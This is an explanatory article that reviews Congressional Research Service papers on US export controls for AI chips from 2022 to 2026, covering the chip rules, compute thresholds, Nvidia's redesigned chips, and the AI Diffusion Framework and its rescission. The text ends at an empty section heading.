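# Congressional Research Service Analysis of AI Chip Export Controls, 2022 to 2025

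## What CRS does, and how US export controls on chips work

Export controls are government limits on what firms may sell abroad. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, restricted sales of the most capable American artificial intelligence (AI) chips to keep them out of China. Developers train AI models on thousands of these chips linked together, and the American firm Nvidia is the leading designer of the chips. BIS tightened the limits a year later. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing rule, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the Framework. That August BIS approved two chips for sale in China, Nvidia's H20 and the MI308 from its rival AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Congress had delegated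 the power to control exports to the executive branch, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which is Congress's research staff, explained to members how the executive branch was using that power.

### A research staff that serves both parties

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is part of the Library of Congress and dates from a 1914 law. It works only for Congress, serving committees and members of both chambers and any party. Most of its work never reaches the public. Its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2020* counted 75,191 responses to individual requests, including 2,575 confidential memoranda, compared with 1,325 new reports and other general papers. Analysts begin most reports on their own initiative, though a request from a congressional staffer can prompt one, according to *What is a CRS report?*, a page on an independent archive of the reports. A 2018 law required a public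 website for the non-confidential reports. *Improved Public Access to CRS Reports on Congress.gov* (Ferguson, 2025) announced that the Library had made them searchable alongside bills.

CRS lists options and does not choose among them. An analyst who urged a committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat to back the same bill would soon lose the trust of one of them. In a profile for job applicants, CRS describes its staff as examining "all sides of an issue" and presenting the effects of each alternative. A report can therefore list opposing options side by side. In one sentence, *U.S. Export Controls and China: Advanced Semiconductors* (Sutter 2025, CRS report R48642) lists both a ban on trading licences for a share of sales and a law that would let BIS charge for licences.

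Even when the wording is neutral, the analyst decides what to include. Sutter devotes about four of the nine pages of main text in R48642 to gaps in the controls and Chinese countermeasures, and apart from the fee idea, the options lean toward closer oversight or firmer controls. The report includes arguments for loosening the controls, which it attributes to "some stakeholders", but it doesn't give a similar list of options for doing so.

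The format of a CRS paper indicates its depth. A Report (numbers beginning with R) is a long paper with comprehensive research on an issue before Congress. An In Focus (IF) is a two-page primer, an Insight (IN) is a short analysis of a current topic, and a Legal Sidebar (LSB) is a brief examination of a recent legal development.

### The papers on AI chips

Six CRS papers are directly relevant to the chip controls. The oldest, an In Focus titled *U.S. Export Controls and China*, was in circulation by August 2020, and Sutter and Casey (2022) updated it seven months before the first chip rule. Three more are dated September 2023. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) discusses how the United States seeks allies' cooperation, *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* (Singh, 2023) explains what the chips do, and *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (Sutter, Sargent and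 Singh, 2023) covers the controls as part of a survey of chip subsidies worldwide. Sutter's R48642 followed in 2025. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (Zirpoli and Elsea, 2026) examines the law on the paid licences.

| Paper | Format | Date | Authors | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF11627 | In Focus | August 2020 version; updated 24 March 2022 | Sutter, Casey | Controls on China before the chip rules |
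| R47558 | Report | May 2023; revised 28 September 2023 | Sutter, Sargent, Singh | Chip policy worldwide, with a passage on the October 2022 rule |
| R47684 | Report | 8 September 2023 | Casey | Coordination with allies; controls on foreign-made goods |
| IF12497 | In Focus | 18 September 2023 | Singh | AI chips and the October 2022 limits |
| R48642 | Report | 22 August 2025; updated 19 September 2025 | Sutter | Chip controls from 2018 to 2025 |
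| LSB11409 | Legal Sidebar | 23 March 2026 | Zirpoli, Elsea | Legality of charging for chip sales to China |

CRS does not appear to have published a separate Insight on the 2022 rule, the 2023 rules or the AI Diffusion Framework. Its public coverage was also late. The three papers of September 2023 describe the first rule, and BIS published its revised limits in the Federal Register on 25 October, less than a month after the last of those papers. R48642, the fullest treatment, came out almost three years after the first rule and three months after the Commerce Department announced the rescission of the Framework. None of the six papers provided an account of the Framework while it was still government policy. Members of Congress may well have had briefings or confidential memoranda in the meantime, so the gap is more in the public record than in what Congress knew.

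CRS revises its papers without changing their numbers, so "R48642" can refer to either of two quite different texts. The August version describes Nvidia's special chips for China in a text box. The September version adds a table that lists each BIS action with the chips Nvidia offered in response, from the A800 and H800 of 2022 to the B40 of 2025. It also gives more examples of gaps in the controls, including a leading Chinese memory maker that BIS had never listed and a guilty plea by the American design-software firm Cadence. Sutter also added total processing performance and performance density, the two measures BIS used to redraw the chip limits in 2023. The August version left out both, a large omission in an account of that rule.

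One option changed between versions because Congress had acted. In August, Sutter suggested that lawmakers require quarterly licensing reports from BIS, and noted that the Senate had passed a bill requiring annual reports. By September the bill was law, and Sutter instead suggested that Congress regularly assess the new annual report.

### From statute to licence

A control starts with a statute. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has lent part of that power to the President since 1940, at first for military equipment and soon afterwards for civilian goods. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, traced what came next. The Export Control Act of 1949 set three purposes that still underlie the system: protecting the domestic economy, furthering foreign policy and guarding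 national security. A successor act lapsed in 2001, and for the next 17 years presidents kept the controls alive by declaring a national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) ended that improvisation. It authorises the President to control dual-use items, meaning products and technology with both civilian and military uses, and it has no expiry date. (A footnote in R47684 has it that ECRA "does contain a sunset provision". Casey evidently dropped a "not", since the next footnote states the opposite.)

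BIS can then control exports by item or by buyer. Controlled items appear on the Commerce Control List under a classification number, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the reason for the control and the destination. The Entity List names foreign firms and other bodies that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Exporters typically need a licence to sell them anything under BIS's jurisdiction, including goods that appear on no control list. A separate Military End User list works similarly for a narrower range of goods. In R48642, Sutter gives the countries on that list as "the PRC, Russia and China", which names China twice. In R47558, Sutter and colleagues give them as China, Russia and Venezuela.

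Companies can often export technology on the control list without a licence. Sutter and Casey estimated that $22.6 billion of the $124.6 billion in US exports to China in 2020 involved listed technology, and that 97.9% of that trade went without a licence. Until May 2020, BIS waived the licence requirement for civilian buyers of many items controlled for security reasons, including chips.

US controls also apply to some goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can forbid a foreign manufacturer to export goods that it made with controlled US technology or software. Virtually all makers of advanced chips use American technology somewhere in the process, so a factory in Taiwan may need US permission to sell to a customer in China. According to Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official quoted by Casey, some allies "bristle" at US law governing their companies, while others are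 glad to see the US do what they lack the legal authority or political will to do themselves.

The last step is the licence application. BIS chairs a review that includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The reviewers follow a published policy, which may call for case-by-case review, where they weigh each application on its facts, or a presumption of denial, where they normally refuse. BIS can also lift the licence requirement in advance through licence exceptions, temporary general licences or the validated end user programme, which since 2007 has let approved buyers receive specified items without a licence for each shipment.

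The review policy can matter as much as the list. Until January 2026, BIS applied a presumption of denial to Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chip, a policy that some lawyers cited by Zirpoli and Elsea described as "effectively barring" the sales. BIS then moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, with conditions, so exporters still needed a licence but had a realistic chance of getting one.

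Sutter and colleagues instead emphasize the discretion BIS keeps even under a presumption of denial. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61.4 billion for sales to the telecommunications firm Huawei and 188 worth $41.9 billion for sales to the chipmaker SMIC, both on the Entity List. The figures show that BIS still allowed large sales to listed firms, but not how often it set the presumption aside, because CRS does not break them down by review policy and BIS's guidance for both firms restricted only certain technologies.

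Sutter and Casey wrote in IF11627 that BIS reviewed $112 billion in licences for China in 2020 and denied 2.2%, or $471 million. But $471 million is about 0.4% of $112 billion, so the 2.2% may refer to the number of applications rather than their value.

### From named firms to a whole country

Between 2018 and 2020, the first Trump administration mostly targeted specific companies. BIS acted against two Chinese telecommunications companies, ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. Casey recounts that Huawei soon got around the restrictions by commissioning its chips from foreign factories that used American equipment. BIS responded in May and August 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. It thereby cut the company off from the main manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan without waiting for those governments to act.

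A list of names has an obvious weakness, because firms can reorganise. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand, Honor, to a Chinese state consortium; BIS never listed the new owner's company, and Honor went back to buying from American suppliers. (Sutter calls Honor a "5G business" in R48642, though the earlier R47558 correctly has it as a smartphone business.)

In the October 2022 rule, BIS instead controlled a class of chips, and the equipment for making them, for China as a whole, so an exporter needed a licence whoever the Chinese buyer was. Sutter and colleagues describe the rule as the exception to a policy that had otherwise "narrowly targeted certain PRC firms or activities" and left most trade open. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, called the new provisions among the most novel and complex that BIS had ever published. BIS also continued to target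 named entities after 2022, adding 140 Chinese or China-linked entities to the Entity List in December 2024 alone.

China's policy of military-civil fusion, which seeks to turn commercial advances to military use, helps explain the change from controls on named military buyers to country-wide controls. Controls on named buyers work only if officials can tell which buyers are military, and Sutter and Casey reported that some experts think Chinese policy makes this harder to tell. A country-wide control avoids the problem but also restricts buyers with no military connection.

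In R48642, Sutter reports that the controls since 2018 have had two aims. One is to keep the US lead in advanced chips and in the computing and AI that depend on them. The other is to slow China's development of rival defence and intelligence capabilities and its drive for a self-sufficient chip industry. Slowing China's chip industry goes beyond a narrow idea of military security, and according to Casey, some US policymakers began in the 2010s to count economic strength as part of national security.

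The two aims can conflict, because sales to China help fund the American lead. SEMI, a trade association for the chip industry, warned BIS in January 2023 that the United States risked losing its leadership in chipmaking equipment unless other countries adopted equivalent controls, since income from older products funds the research behind new ones. Sutter notes that sales to China brought revenue to US firms but also allowed China to develop some competitive capabilities. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014, the year Beijing launched its national chip policy, to $6.8 billion in 2021. By 2024 they had fallen to $4.2 billion, not counting sales through third countries.

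## The October 2022 and October 2023 chip rules, and the gaps CRS found

In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of rivals was no longer enough for advanced chips, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. Casey contrasts this with the "run faster" strategy the United States had followed since the late 1980s, in which American firms sold existing technology abroad and spent the proceeds on developing the next generation. That strategy depends on rapid innovation. If chips are nearing the physical limits of miniaturisation, a rival that buys today's technology has a better chance of catching up.

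### What BIS controlled in October 2022

In R48642, Sutter lists four elements of the October 2022 rule. BIS added advanced chips and certain chipmaking equipment to the Commerce Control List. It tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. It extended the foreign direct product rule, so that a foreign factory using American tools needed a licence to make advanced chips for a Chinese customer. (Singh notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had been making such chips for the Chinese designer Biren.) BIS also issued a temporary general licence that let companies keep making certain goods in China for use elsewhere.

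R48642 leaves out an important fifth element, a limit on what Americans may do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that US persons (roughly, American citizens, permanent residents and companies) needed a licence to support production at certain Chinese chip factories. The rule itself, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), explains that earlier limits on such help generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a prohibited use, and that military-civil fusion made this hard to know. BIS therefore required a licence even when an American supplier could not tell what the chips were for. R47558, the 2023 report on chip subsidies, does mention services by US persons.

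### How the threshold worked

Singh writes in a two-page primer that the rule covers chips with a transfer speed of 600 gigabytes per second or more and computing power "over 600 TOPS" (trillion operations per second). The transfer speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with the other chips training the same model.

The speed limit is right, but the rule has no limit of 600 TOPS. BIS multiplied the number of operations by their bit length, the number of binary digits in the values being processed, and set the limit at 4,800:

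trillions of operations per second × bit length ≥ 4,800

A chip reaches the 4,800 threshold with 600 trillion operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, so Singh's version is correct only for 8-bit arithmetic. Singh's figure would wrongly exempt a chip that performed 400 trillion operations at 16 bits, which would score 6,400 and need a licence, and wrongly include one that performed 700 trillion at 4 bits, which would score only 2,800.

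BIS also requires exporters to use the highest score if a chip works at several bit lengths, and to count "dense" operations, which process every number. Manufacturers may advertise a higher rate for "sparse" data, where the chip skips some of the zeros, so a reader who compared Singh's 600 with the largest number in a sales brochure could easily reach the wrong answer.

### From the A100 to the H20

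Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, shows how the formula works. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992. Its transfer speed is 600 gigabytes per second. The score exceeded its limit and the transfer speed exactly met its own, so the chip needed a licence.

A chip had to meet both limits to be controlled, so Nvidia needed to change only one number. In November 2022 it began marketing the A800, with the transfer speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second and the computing power left alone. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in March 2023. (R48642 puts both redesigns in October 2022. Singh's dates are more precise.)

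BIS closed this route in October 2023. The revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the transfer speed test and defined controlled chips by total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is in effect the same product of operations and bit length as before, and performance density is that product divided by the chip's area. Without a density test, a buyer could link many small, efficient chips that each fell below the limit on total performance. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, BIS explained that some chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training AI with military applications.

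For chips sold for data centres, the new limits work out as follows.

| Total processing performance | Exporter needs a licence if performance density is |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any value |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| below 1,600 | no licence needed under these limits |

The A800 still scored 4,992, so it now needed a licence whatever its transfer speed. The H800, which was more powerful, did too.

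Nvidia then designed the H20, which Sutter describes as a modified H100 with fewer working cores. Its usually reported specifications are 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and a chip area of about 814 square millimetres. Its total processing performance is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, and its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. Both figures fall just inside the third row of the table. A chip about 1.4% faster would have crossed 2,400, where the density limit drops to 1.6, and would have needed a licence.

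Neither measure includes memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 plenty of it. Sutter describes the chip as optimised for memory bandwidth and inference (running a trained model rather than training one). BIS no longer tested transfer speed, so Nvidia could also restore the fast links it had removed from the A800. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 at raw calculation but well suited to serving AI models to users.

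R48642 says that BIS closed the gap partly by "expanding controls to consider" the two new measures. That is accurate, but it omits that BIS also abandoned the test Nvidia had designed around. R48642 also doesn't mention that the 2023 rule extended the chip licence requirement well beyond China, to other countries under US arms embargoes and to many that BIS associates with national security or missile technology concerns. For most of the added countries, BIS would presume approval unless the buyer or its parent company was based in Macau or a country under embargo. BIS extended the requirement to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through third countries, and omitting this makes the later AI Diffusion Framework look like a sharper break than it was.

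### Firms that BIS had not listed

Nvidia's redesigns were legal, and so was the use of several other gaps that R48642 identifies. Some of these gaps exist because an Entity List entry covers only the firm and the subsidiaries that BIS names. Sutter's main example is Honor, which Huawei sold, reportedly along with some of its own research teams and design capabilities. Some experts also say that Huawei made its Ascend AI chips at Chinese factories that BIS had been told about but had not listed.

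In a footnote, Sutter mentioned reports that BIS was preparing to extend the controls automatically to subsidiaries owned 50% or more by listed firms. BIS issued that rule on 29 September 2025, ten days after the date of the updated report, then suspended it for a year from 10 November as part of a trade truce with China. The rule would not have covered Honor even if it had been in force, because Huawei had sold the business outright.

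Changxin Memory Technologies, usually known as CXMT but abbreviated as CXMC in R48642, is a second example. It leads China's efforts to make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips. BIS had not put CXMT on the Entity List, and Sutter writes that it could therefore buy American chipmaking equipment. This is somewhat too simple. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to supply any Chinese factory that makes DRAM, a common type of memory, with features of 18 nanometres or less, even if the factory's owner is unlisted. CXMT reportedly got around this rule by recalculating its chips' features so that they fell outside the limit.

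In December 2024 BIS imposed China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory and DRAM, and on equipment for advanced packaging, the process of joining several chips into one unit. It also extended the foreign direct product rule, which then covered South Korean memory makers operating in China. Some experts cited by Sutter consider high-bandwidth memory a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Beijing has reportedly pressed Washington to relax the control. The new rule did not end sales of the H20, which contained high-bandwidth memory, and BIS did not require a licence for that chip until 2025.

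### Stockpiling, and what sellers know

Sutter argues that firms in China can stockpile chips and equipment because BIS takes time to write a control and may reveal its plans in the process. BIS also sometimes issues general licences that let sales continue for a while after a control begins.

When a commenter asked for longer notice, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. It put the 2022 equipment controls into effect on the day it released the rule, and the chip controls two weeks later. Most provisions of the 2023 rule took effect after a month. But Chinese customers had their longest opportunity to buy between the two rules, when they could get the A800 without a licence for about a year and the H800 for more than half a year. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language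 model.

Sutter writes that a Chinese antitrust condition "may support" stockpiling. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, Chinese regulators approved the deal on the condition that Nvidia let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics processing units, which include the A100 and H20. Sutter's caution seems right, because a Chinese regulator cannot exempt Nvidia from a US licence requirement. The condition therefore helps Chinese buyers mainly while a chip is still uncontrolled. It also gives Beijing leverage. In September 2025 the regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the terms, and Sutter interprets the announcement as pressure to supply more advanced chips.

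The controls also depend on what a seller knows. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that should prompt an exporter to investigate a customer, and added five in the 2023 rule. But under the "knowledge" standard, an exporter has limited liability for a use it did not know about. Some members of Congress criticised Nvidia for failing to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining its chips through third countries. The standard matters because buyers can hide behind intermediaries. Huawei, for example, used separate design firms to have its Ascend chips made at TSMC. Singh pointed out in 2023 that Chinese AI firms could also rent computing power abroad without buying a chip.

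### What Congress's auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the same rules from the exporters' side. For *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (December 2024), it analysed 145 public comments and interviewed four companies, two industry associations and an outside lawyer. It sorted the complaints into ten categories, including complexity, lost business and too little time to prepare.

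CRS and GAO agree that companies redesigned chips to fall just below the limits, and GAO adds that they did so to maintain export revenue. Companies told GAO that the rules covered too much and arrived too quickly, while the critics of BIS whom Sutter cites say that it covers too little and acts too slowly. Both complaints can be true, since a rule can burden a supplier of ordinary components while missing a shell company. But the longer notice that GAO's interviewees wanted would make the stockpiling described by CRS easier.

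BIS officials told GAO that companies were generally complying, meaning that they submitted licence applications in line with the rules. R48642 lists several American firms that were suspected of violations or penalised, but these cases are weak evidence about compliance with the chip rules. The design-software firm Cadence pleaded guilty over sales between 2015 and 2021, before the first chip rule existed. The Justice Department is investigating whether the equipment maker Applied Materials shipped goods through South Korea to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which had been on the Entity List since 2020.

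GAO states that it did not assess whether the rules achieved their aims, and CRS did not measure this either. CRS's examples show that gaps exist, but not how much computing power China gained through them.

### Why the allies mattered

Another country's law can also leave a gap. If the United States refuses to sell an etching machine to a Chinese factory, the factory might buy a comparable one from Japan. The American firm would lose a sale and China would still get its machine. Casey's two general reasons for coordinating controls are that they work better and cost the country imposing them less. He adds that even a unilateral control may have some effect, since a smaller supply can raise the price.

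Coordination was especially important for chipmaking equipment because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produce much of the world's supply. According to the United States, the three governments reached a deal in January 2023. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands had explicitly acknowledged coordinating with Washington when Casey wrote, but Japan's new controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch controls in September. American firms were therefore subject to the October 2022 limits for nine to eleven months before their main foreign competitors faced comparable ones.

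The later controls still allowed some sales. ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, has said that much of its work in China involves older chips and uncontrolled equipment. Sutter and colleagues warn that China can exploit differences in the controls, and say companies worry about being refused licences for sales that competitors are allowed to make.

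Two companies interviewed by GAO said that poor international coordination hurt equipment makers more than chip designers. Equipment makers have strong foreign rivals, while many of the leading chip designers are American. On this reasoning, the United States could restrict Nvidia's chips unilaterally with less immediate risk of losing sales to companies in allied countries, but the risk of losing them to a future Chinese competitor would remain.

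Casey treats the size of the losses as uncertain. A CRS survey in 2000 found estimates of the direct cost of export controls ranging from 0.007% to 0.2% of US GDP, and the long-term effects were even less certain. The Defense Department concluded in 2007 that strict controls on space technology had encouraged other countries, including allies, to build industries that competed with American firms, though some analysts dispute that finding.

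BIS accepted the general point. In the 2022 rule, it promised to replace its unilateral chip control if an international export control group adopted an equivalent, and in 2023 it told a commenter that it shared concerns about disadvantaging American companies. In the December 2024 rule, BIS gave allies an incentive to align their policies with its own by exempting countries that did so from parts of the extended controls.

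### Did the controls speed up China's own industry?

The space example points to a larger objection, which is that the controls might help create the industry they are meant to hold back. If Chinese companies cannot rely on American suppliers, they have more reason to buy from Chinese ones, and Beijing has more reason to subsidise those suppliers.

Sutter replies that Chinese policies "already seek technology 'self-reliance'" and restrict foreign firms' access to the market as Chinese firms become more capable. The timing supports this, since China launched its national chip policy in 2014, four years before the United States began tightening controls and eight years before the first chip rule. China wanted domestic production to meet 70% of its demand for chips by 2025, but in 2021 the share was 16.7%, and more than half of that output came from foreign-owned factories in China.

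The dates show that the controls did not start the policy, but the controls may have accelerated it, and other CRS papers contain some evidence that they did. Casey quotes three scholars who saw China's drive for self-reliance as partly a response to US action against ZTE and Huawei. Sutter and colleagues put Chinese government spending on chips at an estimated $322 billion, of which $143 billion comes from plans reported in December 2022, two months after the first rule. In January 2023, news outlets reported that Beijing was pausing some of its largest chip spending under the strain of Covid-19, so the plans may overstate what it spent.

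A target country can also fail for a long time before it succeeds. Casey cites a study of India's space programme, which also faced foreign export controls. Its author concluded that a country willing to invest heavily would eventually reach a basic level of capability, but that it would take 15 to 20 years.

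## The AI Diffusion Framework and its rescission

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 did not stop Chinese AI firms from training models on rented chips, inside or outside China. Singh, who had noted this gap in September 2023, suggested that lawmakers might give the Commerce Department authority over companies that rent out large amounts of computing power.

The gap came from how BIS defined an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. An American exporter therefore needed a licence to ship an advanced chip to Beijing, but a data centre in Singapore could let a Beijing company use the same chip remotely.

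BIS published the AI Diffusion Framework on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Sutter writes that it aimed to curtail Chinese access to chips and computing power through third countries and to create a secure global network of AI data centres.

### Three tiers of countries

The Framework sorted the world into three groups, which Sutter calls tiers.

| Tier | Destinations | Treatment of the most powerful AI chips |
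|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Exempt from individual licences |
| II | Most other countries | Licences available up to a cap, with separate terms for small orders and approved data centres |
| III | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and North Korea | Presumption of denial |

The Tier I exemption was narrower than Sutter's summary suggests. According to the rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS required a licence for these chips everywhere, with an exception for Tier I that was open only to companies with both their headquarters and their ultimate parent there. An Indian company building a data centre in Germany would still have needed a licence, though BIS would normally have granted it.

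For Tier II, BIS set a default cap of 790 million units of total processing performance per country for 2025 to 2027. The unit is the same one BIS uses to rate a single chip, so the cap converts easily into chips. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* (2025) puts the same cap at 50,000 chips. BIS would presume approval for licence applications below the cap and refuse those above it. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its cap doubled. Buyers outside Tier III could import up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

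If an H100 sustains 40% of its rated 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, a cluster of 49,900 would take roughly two months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS chose for controlling a trained model. A cluster of 1,700 would take nearly five years. The small-order exception therefore suited universities and ordinary businesses, while a country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could still have trained a very large model.

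Large operators could also use the validated end user programme, which BIS had opened to data centres around the world in October 2024. The Framework divided these approvals into two types. A company based in Tier I could seek universal approval to build in many countries. It could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one Tier II country and no more than 25% outside Tier I altogether, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. Companies from Tier I or Tier II could seek national approval, one country at a time, for up to about 320,000 H100-class chips in each. Both types carried requirements on ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff. Sutter expected mainly American applicants, namely Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

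Sutter merges the two kinds of cap. She writes that Tier II countries faced a "per-company per-country" allocation, which describes the cap for companies with national approval but omits the 790 million cap on everyone else. BIS kept the two separate, explaining in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips sent to an approved company would not count against the host country's cap. The 50,000-chip figure, which featured heavily in the debate over the rule, was therefore never a limit on all the American chips a country could host.

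### Controlling the model as well as the chip

The Framework also covered model weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine its outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. It would presume that licence applications should be denied for recipients based outside Tier I.

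BIS exempted published model weights altogether. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model, so each advance in open models would raise the threshold and free some closed models from control.

The control on weights also let BIS regulate cloud computing without treating rental as an export. A foreign customer that trained a controlled model on rented chips would need a licence to take the weights home. If it did so without one, the cloud provider might have helped to break the law. BIS told providers to ask customers from outside Tier I whether they planned to export the model. Companies that bought chips under the Tier I exception also had to certify that they would not rent them to such customers for training controlled models without permission.

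Both measures applied only to training very large closed models. They did not cover a Chinese firm that rented chips to train a smaller model or run an existing one. Sutter describes the Framework as "controls on PRC [People's Republic of China] access to third-party computing centers," which makes the measures sound broader than they were.

### Neither proposed nor rescinded

The Framework was law, although Sutter also writes that it "proposed" a licensing system. The Federal Register (2025) lists it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, and gives the effective date as 13 January 2025. According to the text in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS delayed the obligation to comply until 15 May but let companies use some of the new exceptions immediately. The distinction is important for Congress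 because an agency can abandon a proposal but generally has to issue a new rule to remove a rule already in force.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the Framework. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and harmed relations with other countries, as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. According to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also promised to formalize the rescission in a Federal Register notice and to issue a replacement later.

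Sutter's timeline in the September update of R48642 lists the Framework as "rescinded", although no such notice had appeared by then. The label was premature because the rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. It does reflect companies' experience, since none ever had to obey the caps.

Sutter's classification of the rescission as a loosening needs the same qualification. The rescission removed stricter rules due to start on 15 May, but it changed little in the rules companies were following on 12 May. BIS also issued three guidance papers with the announcement that pointed toward tighter controls. In one, a policy statement, BIS warned cloud providers that customers based in China might be training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains that BIS could use the warning to argue that a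 provider knew of a violation. R48642 does not mention this statement, which bears directly on the cloud access that Sutter says the rescission left open.

Sutter overstates the guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. She writes in her timeline that BIS advised that "any use" of the chips violates US export controls. But in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS wrote that Huawei had "likely" developed or produced them in violation of the controls, and that using them "risks violating" the rules. (General Prohibition 10 bars people from dealing in goods that they know are connected to an export violation.) Her wording probably comes from BIS's first press release, which declared that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world was a violation. BIS replaced the release three days later, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*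 (2025).

### Would the caps have helped China?

The Biden administration wanted to keep the most important AI infrastructure from moving abroad while ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails", as the White House put it in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In January 2025, RAND Corporation researcher Lennart Heim similarly argued that the United States could use its dominance in AI chips to spread security standards abroad and keep the most advanced development at home and among allies. On this view, a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf would accept inspections and limits because nobody else could supply comparable chips in quantity.

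Critics doubted that buyers would accept the terms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that Tier II included close American partners such as Switzerland, Poland, Israel and India, and that these countries would turn to China if they could not rely on American supply. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, goes further, asserting that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with other suppliers. Microsoft had a commercial interest in looser terms, though it was also among the companies best placed to win universal approval.

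The argument that the caps would push countries towards Chinese chips depends largely on whether China had chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. That weakens the argument for 2025, because a country that reached its cap on American chips would have struggled to fill the gap with Chinese ones. Kessler's estimate is less relevant to 2027, the last year the caps covered, and to data centres that take years to plan. The diplomatic objection does not depend on Chinese supply, because a Polish government could resent ranking below Germany whether or not Huawei had chips to offer.

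Sutter does not make this argument. R48642 covers the debate over whether selling advanced chips to China would make it more reliant on American firms, but does not address the same question for Tier II countries, where the Framework would have had its main effect.

### The rules that remained

After May 2025, BIS continued to apply the wider licence requirement of October 2023, which covered Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025, two months after the last update to R48642, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions.

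Even if each GB300 counts as only two H100s, an approval for 35,000 of them comes to about 1.1 billion units of total processing performance, well above the Framework's default three-year cap for an entire country. Under the Framework, G42 and Humain would have needed approved data centre status or a government agreement to buy that many. After the rescission, the administration could set quantities and conditions case by case.

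The rules for other buyers were less clear. Since October 2023, BIS had required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. In the Framework, BIS removed the most powerful chips from that rule, presumably because the new worldwide licence requirement would cover them. It then stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. Read literally, the rules still in use did not clearly require a licence to sell those chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

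BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales did need a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without one in the meantime, and that Trump administration officials disputed that a gap had ever existed. The dispute could arise only because BIS had suspended the Framework without correcting the surrounding text. R48642 described the rule as gone, so its readers would have had no reason to look for the problem.

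### The rule of November 2026

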